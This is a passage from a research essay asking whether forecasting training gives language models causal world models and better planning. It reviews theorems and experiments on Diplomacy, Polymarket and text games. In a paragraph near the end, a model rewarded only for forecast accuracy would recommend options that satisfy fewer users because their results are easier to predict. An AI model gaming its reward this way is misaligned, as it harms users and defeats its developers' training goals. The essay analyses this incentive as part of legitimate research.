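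Researchers use the term "world model" loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term covers video generators and learned simulators, among other things. Here it means an internal representation that a system can use to predict how a situation will develop, including under different actions. A forecaster with a world model can therefore answer "what if" questions as well as "what will happen" questions.

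### Three ways to forecast a rate decision

Suppose inflation is below a central bank's target before half of its meetings. The bank cuts its interest rate at 90% of those meetings and at 10% of the others. Newspapers follow the inflation figures and predict a cut whenever inflation is below the target. Three forecasters have studied the past meetings, and each has learned something different.

- The headline forecaster knows a reporting habit: when newspapers predict a cut, one follows 90% of the time, and otherwise 10% of the time.
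- The data forecaster knows which evidence to trust. It ignores the newspapers, looks up the official inflation figures, and says 90% or 10% accordingly.
- The causal forecaster knows why the bank acts. The law tells the bank to keep inflation near its target, and a lower interest rate pushes inflation up.

All three give the same forecasts at ordinary meetings and have the same expected Brier score, 0.09. They differ only when someone changes part of the system. The table shows each forecast, with its expected Brier score in brackets.

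| Situation | True chance of a cut | Headline forecaster | Data forecaster | Causal forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary meeting, low inflation | 90% | 90% (0.09) | 90% (0.09) | 90% (0.09) |
| High inflation, but a false leak makes newspapers predict a cut | 10% | 90% (0.73) | 10% (0.09) | 10% (0.09) |
| Low inflation, but a new law tells the bank to target employment, which is already high | 10% | 10% (0.09) | 90% (0.73) | 10% (0.09) |

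After the change in the law, the headline forecaster is right only because journalists have worked out the law's consequences. The data forecaster is wrong because it relies on a rule that no longer holds. Only the causal forecaster could predict what would happen to inflation if the bank kept its rate unchanged for a year.

Ordinary test questions would rarely reveal these differences. If a false leak comes before one meeting in 100, the causal forecaster leads the headline forecaster by an average of only 0.0064 per question. Detecting this lead by the two-standard-error rule would take about 620 questions, more than most tests of trained forecasters have used.

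A forecaster can improve its score on some benchmark questions by knowing only the base rates. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) calculated how often the questions that ForecastBench generates from a database of armed conflicts resolve "yes". The rate was about 0% for questions about a tenfold spike in events and 23% for questions about any increase. A forecaster that knew nothing about any war could answer 23% to every question about any increase and get a Brier score of about 0.18.

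### Copying a published forecast

The clearest case of forecasting skill without a model of the world is copying. If a prediction market gives a rate cut a 70% chance, a program of a few lines can look up the price and submit it. The program will be exactly as accurate as the market, but it will have none of the understanding of central banks that the traders may have, and it can't forecast a question that nobody has bet on.

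Hiding a prediction market's current price from a model doesn't fully prevent the model from copying the crowd. In their paper on evaluation pitfalls, Paleka and colleagues give the example of a Manifold question on whether AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. People had been betting on it and explaining their reasoning since May 2023. A model could have absorbed their views from its training text or from a search, which would make comparing its forecast with the crowd's circular.

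One proposal is to measure how much a forecaster improves on the crowd, in which case developers can give it past market prices. Copying those prices would then not be enough for a good score. A good score still would not prove that the forecaster has a world model, because it could also beat the crowd by correcting a regular bias, such as prices that are usually too high for unlikely events.

### When accuracy does require a causal model

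*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves, under three main premises, that some agents must have learned a causal model, no matter how their developers trained them.

1. The agent's decision does not affect the events that determine its score. This is true of prediction tasks, so the theorem can apply to a forecaster.
2. The best decision depends on how the environment behaves.
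3. The agent makes the best possible decision after every "local intervention", an outside change that sets or shifts one variable without regard to the others, and after every random mixture of such changes. The agent knows what has changed, but gets no chance to retrain.

The conclusion is that, in almost all such environments, the agent's decisions alone are enough to reconstruct what causes what, and with what probability, among all the variables that influence its score. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than the best possible, the reconstruction is approximate and may miss weak causes. While the agent's shortfall is small, the errors in the reconstruction grow in proportion to it.

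The proof works by finding the points at which the agent changes its mind. As a simplified example, suppose a forecaster can only answer "cut" or "no cut", and we want to know its chance of a cut when something forces inflation to be high. Call this chance x. We tell the forecaster that a lottery will force a cut with probability m, and will otherwise force inflation to be high. The best answer switches to "cut" when

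m + (1 − m)x = 0.5

If the forecaster switches at m = 4/9, then x must be 0.1. Enough questions of this kind reveal the whole causal structure.

The theorem applies to a forecaster that stays accurate after interventions, but it doesn't establish that training on resolved questions produces one. Richens and Everitt point out that an agent cannot learn a causal model that its training data doesn't determine, and records of what happened usually don't determine the direction of causation. For example, the records of past rate decisions would look the same if the bank followed the newspapers' predictions.

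Most news questions are about events that nobody changed as part of an experiment. But some news describes false leaks, new laws and sudden resignations, and language models have also read many explanations of how central banks work. Forecasting training could therefore teach a model some causal relationships, or teach it to use the ones it already knows. The theorem does not establish how much of this happens.

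A later theorem concerns agents that pursue goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent in an environment with a finite number of states, all of which it can observe. It can get from any state to any other, and the rules never change. The agent can achieve any sequence of up to n goals, with a success rate at least 1 − δ times the best possible. They prove that the agent's choices then determine the probability P of every transition from one state to another, for each action, with an error of at most

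√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The method is to offer the agent a choice between two goals and see which one it pursues. If a maintenance robot goes to find an engineer instead of attempting a repair, its choice suggests that the repair is less likely to succeed.

If an agent handles sequences of 50 goals at 90% of the best possible success rate, its world model's estimate for a transition with a true probability of 50% is off by at most 11 percentage points. With 500 goals, the limit falls to about 3 points. The guarantee is weak for rare events. With 50 goals, the error for a transition with a probability of 1% can be 2 points, so the agent's world model may leave out that transition entirely.

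Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent cares only about the immediate result of its next action, its best possible choices need not contain any information about these probabilities. The argument for a world model therefore depends on the agent being able to reach goals over several steps. A system that only answers forecasting questions doesn't pursue such goals, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. The theorem also shows only that the agent's choices contain the information, not that the agent uses it to plan. Richens and colleagues left open the case where the agent sees only part of its environment, which *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) addresses.

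Richens and Everitt's theorem suggests a direct way to test the second premise. Before and after forecasting training, researchers could ask a model what would happen if someone changed one thing in a situation, and see whether these answers improve as much as its ordinary forecasts do. Freeciv would suit this test because a developer can change one fact in the game and replay it. No one seems to have published such a test.

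### Accurate predictions from an incoherent map

Experiments on simpler systems show that a model can predict almost perfectly while having a badly wrong picture of the system behind its data. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on taxi routes in Manhattan. Each route consisted of a start, a destination and a list of turns. The researchers could check what the models had learned against the true map, which had 4,580 intersections.

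A model trained on shortest routes found the shortest path for 97% of new trips. The researchers then ran two tests of whether it treated places consistently. In the first, called compression, two routes reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination, and the model should allow the same turns afterwards. In the second, called distinction, two routes lead to different situations, and the model should recognise the later turns that are possible in one but not the other. The researchers also replaced some of the model's turns with random legal ones to simulate detours.

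| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Compression (1 is perfect) | Distinction, recall (1 is perfect) | Valid trips, no detours | Valid trips, 10% of turns replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | about 100% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 8% |
| Random walks | about 100% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% |

Replacing 1% of turns reduced the share of valid trips to 69% for the model trained on shortest paths. Even the model trained on random walks had an incoherent map. When the researchers drew the streets that its routes implied, some had physically impossible directions and others would have needed flyovers.

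Checking whether the next turn is legal misses these faults, because making a legal move usually takes little knowledge. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect 4 that has 1,000 rows. A program that picks one of the seven columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, since columns are rarely full. Similarly, a forecaster can get a good score by always predicting no change.

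The random walks probably helped because they included turns no sensible driver would make. The researchers found the same pattern in the board game Othello, where a model trained on synthetic games represented the board more coherently than one trained on championship games. News is more like the shortest paths and the championship games, because governments and companies mostly do what they expect to work. A forecaster therefore seldom sees what follows from the alternatives. This is only an analogy, but it suggests that resolved events are a poor source of knowledge about what would happen if people acted differently.

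In a later paper, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested how a model generalizes when it learns a new task from a few examples. They trained a transformer on planetary orbits in 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted positions almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999). They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, which by Newton's law depends on the masses of the two bodies and the distance between them. The formula that best fit its predictions was different for each of five samples of solar systems, and in three of the five it didn't depend on distance at all. A comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

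When Vafa and colleagues trained Othello models to reconstruct the board, the reconstructions often had pieces wrong but still allowed the right set of legal moves. The models had kept about as much information about the board as their original task required. A forecasting model might likewise learn what it needs to predict whether a bank will cut its rate without learning what the cut would do.

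*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) shows that the result for planets depends on how the data is presented to the model. In a simplified version of the experiment, a transformer given 100 past positions fitted an ellipse to the orbit, as Kepler did. When given only the last two positions, a transformer instead computed gravitational forces internally, as Newton's theory requires. Both methods predict orbits, but only Newton's would help with a new problem such as the path of a rocket. Small changes in training can therefore determine which kind of knowledge a model gains, even though its predictions don't show which it has.

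Teoh, Tomar and colleagues explain one reason for such failures in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025). A transformer can look back at everything it has read, so ordinary training doesn't push it to summarise the current situation. When they also trained transformers to predict their own next internal state, the models did better at planning and reasoning tasks.

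Other experiments had more success with prediction alone. Richens and Everitt describe a study of a model trained only to predict legal moves in Othello. When the researchers altered its internal record of the board, its predicted moves changed to match. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) cites similar findings for chess, but also cites work that found the Othello model's record of the board to be fragmented.

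The strongest positive result is in *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models* (Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner, 2025). They trained transformers on sequences of actions in five small artificial worlds, then extracted explicit rules from the trained models that an ordinary planning program could use to solve problems with new starting points and goals. The training sequences came from random walks and included actions that were impossible at that point, which news seldom provides examples of. These examples allowed the models to learn which actions don't work as well as which do.

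Most of these experiments used models that started with no knowledge and learned a single game or map, whereas forecasting training starts from a language model already trained on text about economics, war and law. The experiments therefore show that accurate forecasts are weak evidence of a world model, but not that trained forecasters lack one. However, Vafa and colleagues found similar incoherence in language models from 2024 and earlier. GPT-4 solved every three-seat seating puzzle in which the clues settled the answer. But it scored only 0.21 on compression, which means that when two sets of clues left the same seating plans open, it often gave different answers about which further clues were possible.

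### Do correct forecasts rest on sound reasoning?

*WORLDREASONER* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models that forecast events correctly also identify the events that matter to the outcome. The benchmark has 345 resolved questions. A model forecasts from a simulated date, usually halfway between the question's opening and its resolution, and can search only articles from before that date. In some versions of the test, it must also draw a graph of the events it predicts will cause the outcome.

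After each question resolved, other AI agents read the later news and built a reference graph of what had led to the outcome. Chi and colleagues counted how many of the five most important events in the reference graph also appeared in the model's graph, with a similar description and a date within a week. They also measured how many of the model's sources had been used to build the reference graph. They tested six models from Google, DeepSeek and OpenAI on up to 120 questions each.

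| Version of the test | Forecast | Key events found | Sources that match the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph, no search | correct | 5.1% | |
| Graph, no search | incorrect | 4.7% | |
| Search, no graph | correct | | 63.7% |
| Search, no graph | incorrect | | 61.5% |
| Search and graph | correct | 10.8% | 62.6% |
| Search and graph | incorrect | 8.0% | 48.0% |

Without search, the models identified almost as many key events when they were wrong as when they were right. With both search and a graph, correct forecasts had clearly better sources but only slightly more key events, about 0.54 out of five compared with 0.40. Drawing a graph didn't make forecasts more accurate either. Models with search were right 68.8% of the time without a graph and 64.4% with one. If the models predicted outcomes by reasoning through causes, their accuracy would probably depend more on whether they identified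 the key events.

However, the measure is harsh, because some of the key events happened after the forecast date and the model had to predict them to within a week. That can be harder than predicting the outcome. The reference graphs also contain mistakes. Human reviewers accepted 68% of the events they checked and rejected 23% for factual errors such as a wrong date. A model might also reason well about causes but be bad at drawing graphs.

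Chi and colleagues compared existing models without training any, so their results don't show whether training a model to forecast strengthens the connection between being right and having good reasons. Running the benchmark on the same model before and after such training would be an easy way to find out.

### What consistency checks measure

Chandak and colleagues ran ten consistency checks from *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) on their model. Three of the checks involve conditional questions of the form "Will Q happen, given that P happens?" One of these requires that the chance of P multiplied by the chance of Q given P equal the chance that both happen.

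Besides the arbitrage measure, which is based on guaranteed betting profits, Paleka and colleagues use a frequentist one. They imagine a forecaster that simulates the world many times and reports how often each event occurs. Its probabilities would be consistent with each other except for sampling noise, and the measure is how many standard deviations the real forecasts are from being consistent.

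Paleka and colleagues found that consistency had a correlation of more than 0.9 with accuracy for some checks, including those on conditional probabilities. They also built a system that adjusted a model's answers to related questions until no set of bets against them could guarantee a profit. This made the answers more consistent on the checks they had optimised for, but not on other checks, and it didn't make the forecasts more accurate. Consistency therefore seems to be more a sign of good forecasting than a cause of it.

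In Chandak and colleagues' detailed results, forecasting training reduced violations only modestly on average. The table shows the changes on the three conditional checks, which are the closest of the ten to "what if" questions.

| Check | Arbitrage violations | Frequentist violations |
|---|---|---|
| P, then Q given P | −15% | −2% |
| P, then Q given P, then R given both | −3% | +1% |
| P, averaged over whether Q happens | −18% | −19% |

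Only the last check improved clearly on both measures. Even a fall in arbitrage violations may not mean better logic, because the measure penalises the same mismatch more heavily near 0% and 100%. If a forecaster gives an event 50% and its opposite 60%, the guaranteed profit is 0.010. If it gives them 95% and 15%, which also add up to 110%, the profit is 0.030. A model that had only learned to avoid extreme probabilities could therefore look more consistent.

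A forecaster can also be consistent without modeling causes. The headline forecaster gives a 50% chance that newspapers will predict a rate cut, a 90% chance of a cut given that they do, and a 45% chance of both. These numbers satisfy the rule exactly, and they are correct, because a prediction in the newspapers is good evidence that inflation is low. But suppose someone asks, before the inflation figures are out, how likely a cut would be if a false leak made every newspaper predict one. The leak wouldn't affect inflation, so the chance of a cut would stay at 50%. The headline forecaster would still answer 90%, and none of the ten checks would catch the mistake.

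## Does predicting events help a model plan its own actions?

The third premise of the worry is that a model that understands the world better will also choose its actions better. To plan, a model needs to know what would follow from each of its options, including the ones it will reject. But resolved news questions show only what followed from the choices people actually made.

The experiments closest to this question so far train models to predict what happens after an action, then test whether the models act better. The models often do, but much of the improvement can have little to do with whether their predictions are correct.

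### Predicting an event and predicting the effect of an action

Suppose demand for a company's products is weak in half of all quarters. Companies cut prices in 80% of weak quarters and 20% of strong ones. The table shows the chance that sales fall.

| Situation | Price cut | No price cut |
|---|---|---|
| Weak demand | 60% | 80% |
| Strong demand | 10% | 20% |
| Average over the quarters in which companies made this choice | 50% | 32% |
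| Average over all quarters, if every company did this | 35% | 50% |

A forecaster that is trained on the records but has no data on demand will learn that sales fall 50% of the time after a price cut and 32% of the time otherwise. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated. But a manager who relied on them would decide against a cut, even though a cut would lower the chance of a fall in sales from 50% to 35%. The forecaster has learned conditional probabilities, which describe what tends to accompany an action. The manager needs interventional probabilities, which describe what happens if someone takes the action regardless of the circumstances.

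A forecaster that reads enough to judge demand for itself can close this gap. Reading helps less if nobody has ever taken the action, because there are no outcomes to learn from. Planning is also difficult because the planner has to predict how other people will react to a move they haven't seen yet. For example, a rival may match the price cut.

Choosing between plans causes another problem, even if the model's estimates are right on average. Suppose every available plan has a 50% chance of success, and the model's estimate for each is equally likely to be 30%, 50% or 70%. The planner picks the plan with the highest estimate, so it tends to pick one whose chance of success the model has overestimated.

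| Number of plans compared | Average estimate for the chosen plan | Its true chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 63% | 50% |
| 10 | 70% | 50% |

When a model picks the plan it rates most likely to succeed, it tends to overestimate that plan's chances, and the overestimate grows as it compares more plans. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. Forecasting training could help by teaching calibration, since a model that knew how unreliable its estimates were would move them toward 50%. But the training calibrates the model on questions about ordinary events, and that calibration may not hold for the plan it rates most highly, which will often be one it has misjudged.

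### Knowing the rules but not the other players

*From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (Ni, Liu et al., 2026) measured these problems in the board game Diplomacy. Seven players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe to capture territories called supply centers. They write their orders in secret and carry them out at the same time, so the result of each move depends on what the other players do. A program can apply the rules to compute the result of any set of orders, including orders that nobody gave.

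The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3 models on records of games between people. The model saw the board and had to write out the next one. Half of the examples also included every player's orders, and the other half included only one player's. The table shows how often the 8-billion-parameter version got the whole board right.

| Training examples | Positions tested | Given everyone's orders | Given one player's orders |
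|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | all | 65.1% | 20.8% |
| 20,000 | movement phases only | 30.8% | 1.8% |
| 320,000 | all | 93.8% | 24.4% |
| 320,000 | movement phases only | 87.7% | 1.9% |

In the game's movement phases, units fight over territory. With sixteen times as much data, the model learned most of the rules for resolving these fights, but it got no better at predicting boards when the other players' orders were hidden. Assuming that no other player moves also gives the right board 1.9% of the time.

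The whole-board test counts a single misplaced unit as a failure, but a more lenient score that counts units one by one leads to a similar conclusion. Given only one player's orders, the model trained on 20,000 examples scored 84.3 out of 100, compared with 81.5 for copying the old board unchanged. Given every player's orders, it scored 97.7.

Ni and colleagues also had the model predict the other players' orders directly. It got 30.7% of them right, compared with 22.6% for guessing each unit's most common order. DipNet, an older program trained on far more human games, got 45.9%. In games where players could negotiate, showing a smaller model the messages its player had sent and received did not improve its predictions of the board.

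To test predictions about actions never taken, the researchers changed one player's orders and held everyone else's fixed. When the change made no difference to the real outcome, the 8-billion-parameter model still predicted a different board 60% of the time if it was given only that player's orders, and 29% of the time if it was given everyone's. Their explanation is that when the model isn't given the other players' orders, it has to guess them, and it may guess differently for each version of the first player's orders. It then treats this difference as an effect of that player's own move.

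### Plans that look better than they are

This weakness makes plans look more successful than they are. In one experiment, DipNet played one country for ten phases and succeeded if it finished with at least as many supply centers as it started with. It succeeded 65.0% of the time in the real game. It also played in a simulation run by a 1.7-billion-parameter model, which predicted each new board from DipNet's orders alone. DipNet appeared to succeed 82.8% of the time in the simulation, but when the researchers replayed the same orders in the real game, it succeeded only 41.2% of the time.

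Part of the drop from 65.0% to 41.2% comes from following a fixed list of orders. DipNet could look at the board before each move in the real game, but it could not adjust in the replay. Even when the model had received everyone's orders, the replayed plans succeeded only 50.8% of the time. Separately, the model overestimated how often plans would succeed, and better general ability did not fix this. OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol, which had no special training for the game, also predicted success about twice as often as it occurred (83.6% against 39.8%).

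A second experiment reproduced the optimizer's curse. Before each movement phase, the agent proposed up to ten sets of orders, a model predicted the board after each, and the agent chose the set predicted to win the most territory. When the model was given the opponents' actual orders, proposing more options improved the results, and a well-trained model was nearly as useful as the game's rules. Without those orders, the predicted gain rose with the number of options, but the real gain hardly changed.

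The same study contains some of the best evidence for the third premise. Ni and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to play by imitating DipNet's orders in 1,000 successful games, then tested it from 200 starting positions.

| Starting point and training games | Success |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model, 1,000 games | 47.5% |
| Ordinary model, 2,000 games | 54.0% |
| Model trained to predict boards on 20,000 examples, 1,000 games | 55.0% |
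| Model trained to predict boards on 320,000 examples, 1,000 games | 59.5% |
| DipNet itself | 61.0% |

Starting from the model that best predicted the board helped more than doubling the number of games to imitate did. With 200 positions, chance typically shifts the difference between two success rates by about five percentage points, so the 12-point gain is probably real.

It is less clear that the gain came from learning to predict consequences. The board predictor had already been trained on many boards and human orders in Diplomacy's compact notation, so it may have learned to write legal orders. The game discards illegal ones, so that alone would improve a player's results. Comparing the predictor with a copy trained on the same boards and orders, but with scrambled outcomes, would have distinguished between these explanations.

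### A better forecaster with worse answers to "what if"

The other half of the study used trading records from Polymarket. When a trader placed a large order, a model predicted whether the market price would be lower, unchanged or higher an hour later. The 8-billion-parameter model was right 65.5% of the time when it was given every order placed during that hour, and 60.2% when it was given only that trader's orders.

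This gap is smaller than in Diplomacy because a large order can move the price by itself. Giving the 1.7-billion-parameter model the other traders' orders raised its accuracy by about one percentage point when the trader placed a large order, but by about 22 points when the trader did nothing.

The researchers then asked how the predicted price would change if the trader had sold instead of bought, or the reverse. Nobody can rerun the market to check, so they used the average price movement after similar orders as a reference.

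| Model | Accuracy of price forecasts | Reversing the order moved the forecast in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, fine-tuned | 59.9% | 52% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 60.2% | 52% |
| GPT-6-Luna, not fine-tuned | 46.1% | 94% |
| GPT-6-Sol, not fine-tuned | 48.5% | 84% |

The models that forecast prices more accurately were worse at predicting whether a different action would raise or lower them. In more than a third of cases, the fine-tuned models' forecasts barely changed when the action changed. The GPT-6 models usually got the direction right but overestimated the size of the effect, by a factor of 1.7 for Luna and 2.9 for Sol.

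The reference is only an average association, so it may differ from the true effect of an order. For example, a trader who has just read good news may buy shortly before a rise that the order didn't cause. The comparison is also between different models, not the same model before and after training. Still, it shows one model can be better at forecasting than another without being better at answering "what if" questions.

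The study is also limited because the opponents in its planning experiments all followed one fixed program, whereas people learn and adapt. The Diplomacy models predicted only one next board, although the opponents could have made many different moves. Ni and colleagues recommend that a planner consider a range of possible responses and how likely each is. Forecasting training might help with this because it teaches models to state probabilities, but the researchers trained their models to copy recorded outcomes and did not test it.

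### How much of the gain comes from correct predictions?

Much of the other research uses text games in which only the agent acts. In ALFWorld, for example, the agent does household tasks such as heating an apple and putting it in the garbage can. It types an action and then reads an observation, a sentence or two about what it now sees.

In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether training a model to predict the next observation helps because the model learns what its actions do. They used GRPO to train copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 20,000 steps from the game. One copy was rewarded when its prediction closely matched the true next observation. Another was rewarded for matching a real observation from an unrelated step, so it learned false consequences. A third was rewarded by coin flip. None of the copies was rewarded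 for completing tasks. The researchers then had each copy play the game.

| Reward during training | Correct predictions | Success in one attempt | Success within 64 attempts | Success in one attempt, without a list of possible actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.8% | 11.5% | 56.2% | 0.02% |
| Matching the true observation | 57.0% | 37.3% | 83.9% | 9.0% |
| Matching an unrelated observation | 27.3% | 34.6% | 83.2% | 14.5% |
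| Coin flip | 52.8% | 30.4% | 87.2% | 14.3% |

When the model could choose from a list of possible actions, training on true observations raised its success rate on a single attempt by 25.8 percentage points. Training on false observations produced 89% of that gain, and training on coin flips produced 73%. Without the list, the model trained on true observations did worst of the three.

A reward set by coin flip can't teach a model what a microwave does, so the gain must have come from other effects of the training. Che and colleagues found that the trained copies more often considered several actions before choosing one and less often looped through the same steps. The untrained model also wasted 63% of its turns on commands the game could not carry out. Training with any of the three rewards in the table brought this below 20% when the model had the list. In one case, a copy trained on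 false observations predicted that heating an apple in the microwave would not work, did it anyway, and completed the task.

Correct predictions were of some use. Success in a single attempt was highest with the true observations, at least when the list was available. In another control, the researchers computed rewards from the true observations but shuffled those rewards among the model's attempts at the same prediction. This lowered success from 37.3% to 28.4%. Shuffling rewards computed from false observations lowered success by only 2.8 points, and it made the model's predictions more accurate.

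### When true observations matter more

*Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*, by Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), reports a different result from a similar control. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning to complete tasks, while also training it to predict the observations that followed its actions. They then repeated the training with the observations shuffled, and again with random text instead of the observations. The results are averages over three runs.

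| Training | Success in ALFWorld | Success in WebShop (online shopping) |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks only | 70.0% | 60.6% |
| Tasks and random text | 69.8% | 60.8% |
| Tasks and shuffled observations | 72.2% | 61.2% |
| Tasks and true observations | 77.9% | 68.6% |

In Lu and colleagues' study, most of the additional gain did depend on true observations. One likely reason is that training on the tasks had already taught the model to write valid commands and avoid loops. Che and colleagues started from a model that still wrote invalid commands and got stuck in loops, faults that almost any training could correct. If this explanation is right, leading AI models are more like the model Lu and colleagues studied, because they have already been trained extensively on tasks. They would probably learn little from a coin flip, but learning correct consequences might still help.

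The benefit of learning to predict correct observations depends on the training loss and the model. When Lu and colleagues used the standard loss for predicting text, the success rate in ALFWorld was 68.5%, lower than without any prediction training. Their own method gives less weight to words that nobody could predict, such as random product codes. It raised the success rate in ALFWorld by 7.9 percentage points for the weaker model, but by only 3.0 points for a stronger model with 7 billion parameters.

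In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried the same method with a different model and training algorithm. The method scored 85.4% in ALFWorld, compared with 63.5% for ordinary reinforcement learning. But in ScienceWorld, a harder game based on school science experiments, it scored 35.6%, compared with 39.3% for ordinary reinforcement learning.

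They argue that predicting an observation isn't enough, because the agent also needs to know whether the predicted situation is a good one. In one of their examples, the agent must select a non-living thing and then move it into a box. If it selects "air", the game continues normally, but the agent can't put air in a box. None of 24 attempts succeeded after the agent selected air, compared with 19 of 24 when it went to the hallway instead.

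Their own method therefore combines prediction with evaluation. At each step, the agent proposes four actions, a separate model predicts what the agent would see after each, and a third model estimates the chance of success from there. Training makes the most promising action more likely. This risks favoring actions that the third model overrates, so the researchers also return to earlier points in some games, try a different action and play to the end. The training relies on the models' comparisons only to the extent that these real results support them.

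| Training | Success in ALFWorld | Success in ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 63.5% | 39.3% |
| With extra attempts from earlier points, but no predictions | 78.5% | 40.8% |
| Full method | 87.5% | 52.9% |

In ALFWorld, more than half of the improvement came from the extra attempts. In ScienceWorld, almost all of the improvement came from evaluating predicted consequences, which is good evidence that prediction can help an agent act.

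Gao and colleagues also found that the predictor has to keep learning. In a simpler version of the method, they stopped updating it after the start of training, and the agent's success rate in ScienceWorld was 38.7%, no better than with ordinary reinforcement learning. As the agent improved, it reached situations that the old predictor had rarely seen. A forecaster trained on past events could have the same problem once someone uses it to make decisions, since those decisions may lead to situations unlike any in its training data.

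The remaining studies are less informative about what causes the improvement. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a model follows an expert's demonstration, tries its own alternatives at each step and learns to predict the results. For example, it might enter an invalid date on a flight-booking site and learn to predict the error message. The model therefore learns from actions that the expert never took. Zhang and colleagues report that it performed better across eight environments than a model that only imitated the expert, and that it was a better starting point for reinforcement learning. But this comparison doesn't show that the model had to learn the correct consequences, since Che and colleagues found large gains from false ones.

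A model can also use another model's predictions without further training. *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning*, by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), compares the same agent's choices with no predictions, unreliable predictions and perfect predictions. Perfect predictions improved the agent's choices, but unreliable ones made them worse than they were with no predictions. An agent that consults a forecaster would therefore need a way to identify which predictions to ignore.

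### How forecasting the news differs

Most of these models learned to predict the direct result of an action within one turn of a game, and even the Polymarket models mostly looked only an hour ahead. A news forecaster predicts events weeks ahead and has no part in causing them. Household games also follow fixed rules, which makes them much easier to predict than parliaments. The predictor used by Gao and colleagues gave the exact next observation 99.7% of the time when it followed from what the agent had already seen, but only 26% of the time when the action revealed new objects.

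In the games, an agent can also return to the same point and try something else, whereas nobody can rerun the Ukrainian parliament's vote with a different nominee. Researchers mostly tested each agent in the environment where it had learned to make predictions. Lu and colleagues also tested an agent trained in ALFWorld on shopping tasks in WebShop, a different environment. It completed 10.8% of them, compared with 5.7% for an agent trained without predictions. For news forecasting to help with planning, the benefit would have to carry over much further, from predicting other people's affairs to choosing actions in a new setting.

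News may be better than household games for learning how other people act, though, because many news questions are about decisions by governments, companies and courts. The Diplomacy models failed mainly because they couldn't predict what other people would do, and training on news could give a model the knowledge they lacked. To use it in planning, the model would still have to predict how people would respond to a move that nobody has made before.

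### Questions about decisions

Training a model to forecast is most likely to help it plan when the questions include an action, such as the "If I do X, will I regret it?" questions in Levy's training data. Levy hopes that models will learn to predict which advice a user would be glad, in hindsight, to have followed.

These questions have the same structure as a decision, but their answers come from people who chose to act. Suppose half of the people with a job offer are keen and half have doubts. Of the keen people, 90% accept and 10% would regret it. Of the doubtful people, 10% accept and 50% would regret it. Among those who accept, the share with regrets is

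0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.14

A model that can't tell the two groups apart will learn to answer 14%, which is right for people who were going to accept anyway. But if a doubtful person accepts because of this reassuring forecast, their true chance of regret is 50%. Half of the people turn the job down and never find out whether they would have regretted taking it, so their questions can't be resolved.

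More detail about each person would help, because the model could then learn that doubtful people regret the choice more often. A more reliable solution is to use cases in which chance decided who did what. If a city allocates places in a training scheme by lottery, for example, the winners and losers differ only by luck, so comparing their later earnings shows the scheme's effect. Companies run similar tests when they randomly assign visitors to one of two versions of a web page. Questions about the results of such experiments would reward a model for predicting the effects of actions. But nobody decides at random whether to start a war or change an interest rate, so this method can't cover many of the decisions that matter most. Simulated games such as Freeciv could supply some of the missing cases, if skill in the games carries over to the real world.

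Rewarding a model only for accurate forecasts can also lead it to choose actions with predictable results over actions with good ones. Suppose a model recommends an option and forecasts whether the user will be satisfied, and its reward depends only on the forecast's accuracy. If one option satisfies 60% of users, the best possible expected Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 (lower is better). If another satisfies only 5%, it is 0.05 × 0.95, or about 0.05. The model would therefore get a higher reward by recommending the option that satisfies fewer users. The developer can avoid this by having someone else choose the options and training the model only to forecast their results.

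Levy's results don't yet show whether decision questions help with decisions, because he didn't test advice or planning. He used ordinary Metaculus questions, such as whether an AI model would reach a certain score on a mathematics benchmark by May.

A direct test would be to train three copies of a model for the same length of time, one on ordinary forecasting questions, one on decision questions and one on decision questions with shuffled outcomes. Each copy would then choose moves in Diplomacy without seeing the other players' orders, and the game's rules would determine how well the moves worked. If the copy trained on decision questions with real outcomes chose better moves than the other two, that would be evidence that forecasting can teach planning, and that the benefit comes from learning what actions lead to.

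## Which dangerous capabilities could the gains reach?

The fourth premise of the worry is that the gains from forecasting training reach dangerous capabilities. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, Musheno treats a capability as dangerous when it substantially weakens a constraint that now makes some harm difficult. Forecasting could weaken such a constraint by letting people predict what they would otherwise have to find out by trying.

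Such knowledge is very useful when a trial takes weeks or can happen only once, but it adds little when a trial takes seconds. AI research stands to benefit most, because its experiments are expensive and there are records of thousands of past ones to train on.

### Predicting which research idea works

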